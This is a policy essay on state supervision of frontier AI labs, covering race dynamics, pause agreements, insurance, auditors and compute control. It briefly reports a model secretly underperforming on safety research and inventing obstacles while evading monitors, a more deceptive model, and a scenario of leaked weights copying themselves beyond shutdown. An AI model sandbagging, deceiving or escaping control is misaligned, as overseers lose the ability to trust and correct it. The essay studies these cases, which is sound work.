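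The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would add no new precautions, and again on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are some of the average estimates for the catastrophic level:

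| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With them, five still had a chance of more than 10%, and none fell below 5%. Adding these figures together would be wrong because one event could count under several risks.

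The estimates probably overstate the risk of catastrophe in the ordinary sense. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to something like democracy. The financial threshold is low, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend twice that sum on buildings and equipment in a quarter. Some of the experts also volunteered for the study, and they may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that specialists often think extreme outcomes are more likely than people with a good forecasting record do.

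Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, for a much worse event that kills about 800 million people. The stricter definition explains some of the difference, but nobody knows how much. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths equals 80,000 expected deaths, and a 0.35% chance equals 2.8 million. These estimates are very rough because they multiply a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss, but even someone who accepts only the lowest forecast has a reason to take premise 1 seriously.

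### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that when models improve, companies still have to build products around them, and people have to change how they work. These changes happen most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to notice and correct failures.

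Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model's developer can do much about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so an email filter is the better defence. They would control AI systems through familiar engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers because this would concentrate power and leave everyone else unprepared when the technology spread anyway.

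Some of this fits the events of 2026 well. A misconfigured network let the models into real systems, and ordinary engineering discipline could have kept them out. But slow adoption does not protect people from every danger. A criminal can use a hacking model the day it comes out, while the hospital he attacks may need years to replace its old software. Slow adoption by banks and schools also does little to protect people from dangers that begin inside the labs, which adopt their own models almost at once. METR's October study of Anthropic found that AI was probably already speeding up research there.

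Other sceptics reject only some of the dangers. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon worries more about AI that helps small groups make weapons of mass destruction. In another chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might still attack first if it wrongly expected a rival to gain this first-strike ability.

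Premise 1 is well supported for cyberattacks, though it is uncertain whether even a very large one would cause catastrophic loss of life. The support is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody knows how much the need for materials and practical skill still holds novices back. It is weakest for a lasting loss of human control, where the evidence consists of small failures and arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Even a small chance of any of these would matter, but if the chance is small, the case for supervision depends heavily on how carefully developers would behave without it.

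### What a firm stands to lose

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $50 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $50 billion. The shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. The remainder, at least $49 billion, is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it.

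Suppose the company could remove the risk by spending $5 billion on better safeguards. Society would be $45 billion better off, but the shareholders would be at least $4 billion worse off. Managers who cared only about the shareholders would not spend the money.

Companies fear lawsuits and the loss of their reputation, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts judged developers moderately to highly vulnerable to AI risks for such reasons. The $1 billion already includes these losses, because it assumes that the company loses everything it has, whether to courts or to departing customers. Liability and reputation are much more effective deterrents against harms that a company could survive and pay for. The discussion of premise 3 considers whether insurance or different liability rules could close the gap.

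Reputation is also a weak safeguard because customers can judge only what they have seen. A company that runs a 1-in-1,000 risk every year has a 95% chance of a spotless record after fifty years, in which case its customers could not tell it from a company that ran no risk.

Managers are not quite as selfish as the example assumes. They and their families would suffer in a global catastrophe too, and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 show that a lab will sometimes give up revenue for safety. The example also leaves out benefits to other people. If the model helped cure diseases, society might gain far more than the company earned, so stopping the release could be a mistake despite the risk. The example is therefore a much stronger argument for compulsory safeguards than for a ban.

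Calculations of this kind can also give any answer one wants if nobody knows the probability of disaster. Posner did one for a particle collider that some critics feared could destroy the earth, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. He put the collider's net value at $400 million before counting the danger, and at minus $100 million after allowing for a 1-in-10-million chance of destruction each year. But Parson calculates that using European physicists' estimate of at most 1 in 500 million, the danger would subtract only about $10 million and the collider would be worth building.

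The probability of disaster would also determine whether the AI company should spend $5 billion on safeguards. But whatever that probability is, the shareholders bear at most a fiftieth of the expected loss.

### How a race reduces safety

In the example above, the company takes too much risk because other people would suffer the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that a race can also lead developers to take too much risk, even if a disaster would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

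In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams with an enmity of 0 therefore do not mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

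In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose perfect safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning to about 51%, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. It also creates a 1% chance of disaster if it wins. Because it wins only about half the time, this risk reduces its expected payoff by about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same.

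As both teams become less safe, victory is worth less to them because it is more likely to end in disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, cutting safety by another 0.01 raises a team's expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 through a better chance of winning, but lowers it by the same amount through a greater risk of disaster, so neither team has a reason to cut further. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5, when both were perfectly safe, to 0.25, but a team that returned to perfect safety alone would do even worse.

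For *n* teams and a maximum capability of *µ*, the safety level in this version is *µ* / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Close rivals are dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, again up to a limit of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level also falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%.

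The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, all capabilities known | 42% | 67% |

More teams can occasionally make the race safer, when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

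The case for transparency is weaker if labs race harder when they know how close their rivals are, because a detailed public report on a new model could then do some harm that a confidential report to a regulator would not. In a collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that governments, by contrast, are most likely to miscalculate when they have to guess at each other's progress. Both claims could be right, because the race model assumes that teams never hold mistaken beliefs about each other.

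The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. This is true of everyday reliability, since nobody wants to buy a model that ignores instructions, but less true of precautions against rare disasters. Protecting a model's weights from foreign spies, for example, is expensive and does not make the model more useful to customers. The assumption that one winner takes everything also does not match the actual industry, where several labs have sold competing models for years. The percentages are therefore illustrations, and the useful result is whether rivalry increases or reduces safety.

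Some evidence suggests that labs behave this way. Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that labs already cut corners. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that companies had become better at testing but doubts that this explains all of the change, because models kept reaching the public with faults that were known or easy to find. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did.

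### Agencies that race foreign rivals

A defence research agency has no shareholders to please, and its government would bear more of the harm from a disaster than a company would, because some of the victims would be its own citizens. In a global catastrophe, those citizens could still be a small share of the victims. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if deaths were spread evenly, about 96% would be in other countries.

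Rivalry probably matters more to an agency than money does. Enmity is likely to be greater between the American and Chinese armed forces than between two companies in California. Some officials might consider a rival's victory worse than an accident, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. Hegseth's instruction in January 2026 to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed is the kind of choice the model predicts.

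In a report for CNAS, Danzig argues that superior weapons deter attacks but not accidents, so the usual military strategy of staying ahead is not enough to keep a country safe. Other countries also tend to copy new technology soon after it appears, and some of them will spend less on safety. An accident with their AI could hurt Americans as much as an accident with American AI.

How far countries are really racing is debatable. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small to be called an "arms race". Spending has grown since, but DARPA's whole budget is still tiny compared with what the large companies invest. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that China puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries than on reaching the most advanced systems first. But an article in Foreign Affairs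 (2019) warned that the mere perception of a race could make countries rush to deploy unsafe systems.

Public bodies can misjudge the risks of their own projects even without a foreign rival. In July 1999, after newspapers reported fears of a disaster at the Brookhaven collider, the laboratory's director asked four scientists to assess the risk. By the end of September they reported that the collider was safe and that there was no reason to delay it. International Business Times recounts Posner's objection that the assessors either planned to take part in the experiments or had a deep interest in them. The assessors were probably right, since the collider has run since 2000 and later research strengthened the case that such a disaster is impossible. But they would have faced the same pressure to approve the project if the collider had been dangerous.

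Posner wanted a separate centre to assess catastrophic risks. The Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) criticised his proposals for doing little to correct the bad incentives that had left society unprepared. According to the blog, the centre came closest to doing so, because a body that has to justify its existence has some incentive to convince people of the risks. The same incentive could lead the centre to exaggerate them.

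## Whether firms, insurers or private auditors could do the job

Even if developers left alone take too much risk, the state may not be the best body to stop them. Premise 3 is that private arrangements cannot correct the problem and the state can. The first part is true only if company self-checks, agreements between labs, liability backed by insurance, and licensed private auditors would not be enough. The second depends on whether governments have the people, money and computers to do better.

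### Companies that check themselves

A lab knows its models better than anyone else does. Its staff see a new model months before outsiders do and can change it without waiting for a hearing. Three cases from 2026 show how well labs oversee their own models.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, which is how well a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No licensing rule forced OpenAI to drop the model, and doing so must have been expensive, so the decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad result.

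The company's checks worked less well on GPT-6 Astra. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company never found the exact cause. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding. But labs increasingly use models for safety research, and a lab could be falsely reassured by work that a model had done badly without disclosing it.

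Anthropic's case was much less serious, but the company was slow to notice it. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up in spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites at the same time, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Staff would probably notice a major attack sooner than one odd web form, but the delay shows that Anthropic had weak control over its own experiments.

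Nobody can work out a success rate from such cases, because the public mainly hears about faults that companies find and choose to disclose. A lab also cannot make its rivals careful, so OpenAI's decision to shelve a model did nothing to stop another company from releasing a worse one.

### Agreements between labs

Labs could solve that problem by agreeing to be careful together. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that becomes safer alone loses ground, but all the teams gain if they become safer at once. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint measures such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other and sharing computing power for safety research. Labs already do a little of this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry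 body, announced an agreement to share information among its members.

The most ambitious plan that Felstead discusses is "coordinated pausing", a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Testers examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
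4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step matters most, because it stops rivals from overtaking the lab that found the problem. It is also the step most likely to be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, and joint safety testing would probably pass. But they normally treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever the reason for it, and a joint promise to stop developing a product looks a lot like one. Felstead's assessment of the plan depends on who makes the labs pause:

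| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because the labs have agreed on nothing |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause after a failed test | Considerable: a court may find it automatically illegal |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Uncertain: objective tests would help the labs' defence |
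| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging labs to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four paying users of the companies' chatbots filed an antitrust suit, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress for rules, but argue that a joint slowdown would deprive subscribers of better products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they based the complaint on the companies' public statements. The suit may well fail, because praising the same idea on the same day is weak evidence of a binding deal, but it will still make company lawyers nervous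 about the next joint statement.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations, but Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the labs need not wait for one. The waiver has little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

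Antitrust specialists are calmer about it but mostly agree. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, collects the views of experts. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. Guidance would help with testing and accident reports, but it would help less with a pause, because private citizens can sue even when the agencies approve. Felstead proposes that Congress amend a 1993 law on joint research to protect short, reviewable pauses for specific dangers.

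Even if Congress did so, the labs would still have to catch any member that secretly kept training, and the agreement would not bind companies that refused to sign it. The more careful the members became, the more a lab outside the agreement could gain by racing. In Felstead's table, the version with no antitrust risk also binds every lab under the same law and requires a government.

### Liability and insurance

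Liability works without any agreement, because a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it and can choose the cheapest way to do so. But this incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed what the developer owns. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion ran a 1-in-1,000 risk of doing $50 trillion of damage, and at least $49 billion of the expected loss fell on other people.

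Compulsory insurance might narrow this gap. An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the lab, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse cover to a reckless developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a "regulatory effect". It does not always outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. Some insurers have underpriced cover to gain customers, or encouraged safety paperwork that changed nothing.

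Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that labs being too poor to pay for their accidents was not the main problem, though he had expected it to be. Alphabet and Microsoft could easily survive a $20 billion claim. He thought such a claim might bankrupt Anthropic, but the company now earns nearly that much in a quarter. He thinks an insurer could do more about overconfidence, the race for customers, and research that no lab wants to pay for because its rivals would benefit too. An insurer that covered all the major labs would gain from making each of them safer, so it could afford that research. Trout would prefer a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, and a law that requires cover only for catastrophes. He would also forbid labs to meet that requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

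The plan works only up to about $20 billion, the most Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, gives a similar limit and describes larger disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but uninsurable. It also predicts that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, much as they have with cyberattacks.

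For the $1 trillion company, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover against a 1-in-1,000 disaster would be $20 million, or 0.04% of the missing $49 billion. Trout answers that big and small disasters often have the same causes, so an insurer that prevents the small ones will prevent some of the big ones too. This is plausible for careless network security, which lay behind several of the summer's break-ins. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it can do great harm, since the insurer would see no smaller claims first.

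The law could instead make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer ran. Whether the developer could pay depends on how likely smaller accidents are. If the company has a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that reveals the danger, a court would have to charge $500 billion for the expected penalty to match the $50 billion expected loss. The company could just about pay that penalty. If the chance is only 1 in 100, the penalty rises to $5 trillion, five times what the company is worth.

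Trout has also suggested that the state could insure what private insurers will not, and charge developers a premium based on their risk. In principle this closes the gap completely, because the premium acts as a tax on risk. But to set the premium, officials would have to inspect each lab to find out how dangerous its work was. American nuclear power similarly combines insurance with inspection. Reactor owners buy private insurance and share a further pool of money, roughly $16 billion in all, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the reactors.

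### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed private inspection backed by public authority in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the plan in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). They argue that governments write laws too slowly and cannot easily hire top engineers, while companies that set their own standards answer to no elected official. In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants. Every developer must hire a licensed private regulator, and these regulators compete to find the best way of achieving that result.

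In an illustrative scheme to reduce the risk of biological weapons, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts licenses a testing company only if it shows that its methods justify high confidence that a model it approves will not help terrorists make certain toxins. The testing companies compete on price and convenience, while the licence is supposed to keep their standards up. The experts keep checking them, and a company that is too lenient with its clients can lose its licence and therefore its business.

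Licensing private regulators would attract investment in better tests, and a government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a whole industry. A good testing company could also work in several countries if each one licensed it.

Hadfield and Clark warn that a regulator that depends on developers for its income may help them to cheat. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies badly underestimated the risk of many investments, and no government body formally supervised them. American aviation officials let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed, and had too little money to supervise that work. Competition also needs enough customers, and Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers would be too few. There are about five leading frontier labs. A testing company that lost one as a customer might lose a fifth of its income,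 so it would be reluctant to fail that lab's model.

Rewards for the regulators are hard to design too. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers learn how closely the regulators are looking and adjust. It recommends paying regulators steadily and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

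If private regulators did the job, the government would have to discover what they missed. It can do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes and comparing the regulators' records. For very rare catastrophes, a clean record is little evidence that a regulator is competent, just as it is little evidence that a lab is safe. The government would have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which requires experts about as good as the people it is supervising.

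A regulatory market also depends on the state. *Both eyes open* assumes a government powerful enough to make AI companies use a regulator. If audits are voluntary, as they were before the September commitment and in practice still are, the least careful lab is the most likely to refuse. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form than some of its supporters want. Private bodies could do much of the inspecting, but they need a state to force developers to accept them and to punish auditors that fail.

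### What only a state can do

A private auditor sees only what its contract allows, and the company can limit what the auditor publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's October study. A legislature can give inspectors a right to documents that companies cannot negotiate away, as the EU has done, and courts can punish managers who lie.

Some of the information a tester needs is secret. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to steal a model, or which steps in making a weapon terrorists still cannot complete. Private experts can get security clearances, but the government decides who gets them and what they may read. Governments do not always use this advantage well. Anthropic says officials never told it in June about the suspected Chinese bypass of Fable's safeguards.

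A law can also bind all the labs in a country at once. This removes most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since a lab that delays a release knows its domestic rivals must meet the same standard. Labs still face pressure from foreign rivals. Congress can bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot, except by controlling what Moonshot sells in the United States or which chips it can buy. To reduce that pressure, governments need agreements with each other, which can fail for the same reasons as agreements between labs.

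Finally, a state can make a company stop. An insurer can cancel a policy and an auditor can refuse a certificate, but a lab can carry on without either unless the law requires them. The Commerce Department got two models shut down within hours of sending a letter.

### What the state's testers have to work with

These powers are of little use to officials who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. CAISI is small for the job. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million, and it probably has no more than a few dozen staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million (roughly $85 million) a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Both budgets may have changed since, but the difference is large enough to help explain why the labs credit the British institute with finding more flaws.

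Pay explains less of the difference. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $197,000, and the British institute has advertised technical posts at a similar level, up to about £145,000. Both are far below what the labs offer. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million, enough to cover CAISI's annual funding of $10 million for twenty years. People do take large pay cuts for work they think matters, but they are less likely to do so for an office that has lost two directors in a few months and may not publish its results.

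The British institute also has priority access to public computers that the government values at about £1.5 billion. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has more than 5,000 AI chips, enough to run and study large models but far fewer than the AI labs use to train theirs. CAISI has no comparable machine. It could borrow time from the Energy Department's laboratories or accept help from the AI labs, and Anthropic promised computing power for government tests in June. But a tester that relies on a company's computers is in an awkward position if that company's models get bad results.

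With its present resources, the American government could not inspect the frontier labs thoroughly even if Congress ordered it to. But this shortage is much easier to fix than the problems that keep insurers and voluntary agreements from doing the job. Britain's institute costs about as much in a year as Anthropic earns in half a day. Congress could fund an American institute of the same size, or make the labs fund it, without any scientific or legal breakthrough. Hiring staff would take longer than finding the money, which is one reason it matters when a government starts.

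### The closing window

A government could let private arrangements run for some years and take over if they failed, but this plan is sensible only if the government will still be able to take over. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it may not be. He works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, and he examines how they could lose that ability.

His answer starts from a fact about hardware. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster of them can run the finished model. Governments can find a huge data centre and watch what it does. They would struggle to watch every small group of chips in the world. Barnett therefore imagines an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of computation, moves most AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would make the limit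 useless. Such a regime could break down in stages, though not necessarily in this order:

1. Chips spread. Smugglers move them, smaller countries buy them, and governments that expect a ban hide stocks in military sites. Barnett thinks this would be difficult to reverse.
2. Training needs fewer chips. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability, and new techniques let small clusters in different places train one model together. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm.
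3. A lab trains a model that is catastrophically dangerous. Governments now have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no known method can prove to a rival country that a lab has deleted every copy.
4. The weights get out, through theft or a deliberate release. If the model can also copy itself to new computers and earn or steal the means to run there, even shutting down large parts of the internet might not stop it.

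Politics could also end the chance of an agreement. Businesses and armies may come to depend on AI, labs may grow rich enough to defeat any restriction, and a war between the United States and China would end the necessary talks. Barnett considers some of these problems reversible, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite their deep distrust.

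The second stage may move fastest. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 400 in five years at the low estimate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high one. That range is too wide for a government to plan around, and Barnett accepts that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early by finding out where the chips are, building location tracking into new ones, keeping chip-making in a few countries, requiring labs to report what their models can do, and starting talks with China.

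A rule to act before an invisible deadline can justify almost any measure at almost any date, so the benefits of each measure still have to outweigh its burdens. Some of Barnett's proposals, such as the reports from labs, would impose little burden, but others would impose more. For example, he would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power instead, which would make universities and start-ups depend on the same few cloud companies that already dominate the industry.

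Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is also very broad, covering any system that could substantially help to build a more harmful one. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, the third stage may have begun, and a limit on training would no longer be enough by itself. The first stage looks less advanced, since a few large companies still own most of the world's AI computing power. He also says that his measures matter more to a government that might someday want to stop a training run and be sure it had stopped than to one that would be content with liability or company reports.

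## Whether the state can be trusted with the power

If a government acts early, as Barnett recommends, officials gain power over the labs before anyone knows how well those officials will use it. Premise 4 is that state supervision removes more risk than it adds. Supervisors could serve the largest labs, block useful models by mistake, or punish companies the president dislikes. A state that ran the most advanced AI itself might gain more power than anyone could check.

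### Rules that favour large labs

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, sees the labs' own proposals as an attempt at capture. In November Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Sacks replied that such rules create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

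Suppose tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

Sacks made a related complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 needed in 2025, and Sacks expects it to cover ordinary start-ups soon. California largely avoids this problem by imposing its fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislatures that exempt small companies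 to protect competition therefore accept some of that risk.

Some supporters of regulation are uneasy about who is proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that its chief executive should not set the industry's pace. This is a good reason for someone else to draft the law, but it does not show that the proposals are wrong, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk.

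Companies can also capture a regulator without lobbying for a particular rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulator and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it gives AI as a prime example. CAISI's testers depend on the labs for access to models, and may hope to work for them one day, so they could come to see risks much as the labs do. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out. It also expects many other groups to put pressure on a central AI regulator. For instance, a profession that feared replacement might ask the regulator to declare its work too dangerous to automate.

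Adam Thierer, in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites airline regulation as a warning. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to run it in the 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured the board so completely that Congress should abolish it. Congress did, but kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety. A regulator that controls prices and entry has far more to offer established firms than one that looks for a few specific dangers. But the FAA was vulnerable to capture too, as its reliance on Boeing over the 737 MAX showed.

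Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the labs to slow down if they wished, but not to ask for an approval process or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". The European Union is strengthening liability too. From December 9, 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product, so a maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. This kind of liability does not favour incumbents, but it is too weak to deter the largest disasters.

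The labs could still influence the government if they were left unregulated. The White House worked out its unpublished testing framework with the largest labs, and smaller labs still cannot read it. When a legislature debates a rule in public, start-ups and critics can at least see what the large labs are asking for and object.

### Mistakes and lost innovation

Thierer mainly argues against full or partial state ownership of AI companies. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so companies have to try them to find out, and that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. Officials who choose which firms and methods to support would tend to choose established ones. He expects nationalisation to bring licences and lengthy reviews, and to end the lead over other countries that private investment gave the United States.

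This is a strong case against letting officials decide what labs build, but a weaker one against testing a few frontier models for catastrophic dangers. Thierer himself accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a better answer than ownership, and he does not weigh the lost innovation against the harm a catastrophe would do.

The comparison depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 billion a year to society and a safety review delays it by 60 days, at a cost of about $16 billion. If the model might cause the $50 trillion disaster from the earlier example, and the review would certainly prevent it, the delay is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 3,000. If the review would catch the danger only half the time, the chance has to be above about 1 in 1,500. A 60-day review could therefore be worth its cost for the most dangerous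 models even if requiring one for every model was not.

Regulators have a reason to delay too much. The public blames them for a disaster they allowed, but few people notice a medicine that arrived two months late because its inventors were waiting for a model to be approved. Regulators can also approve a dangerous model. Once it passes an official test, it may seem safer than if it had never been tested, and its developer and customers may take fewer precautions.

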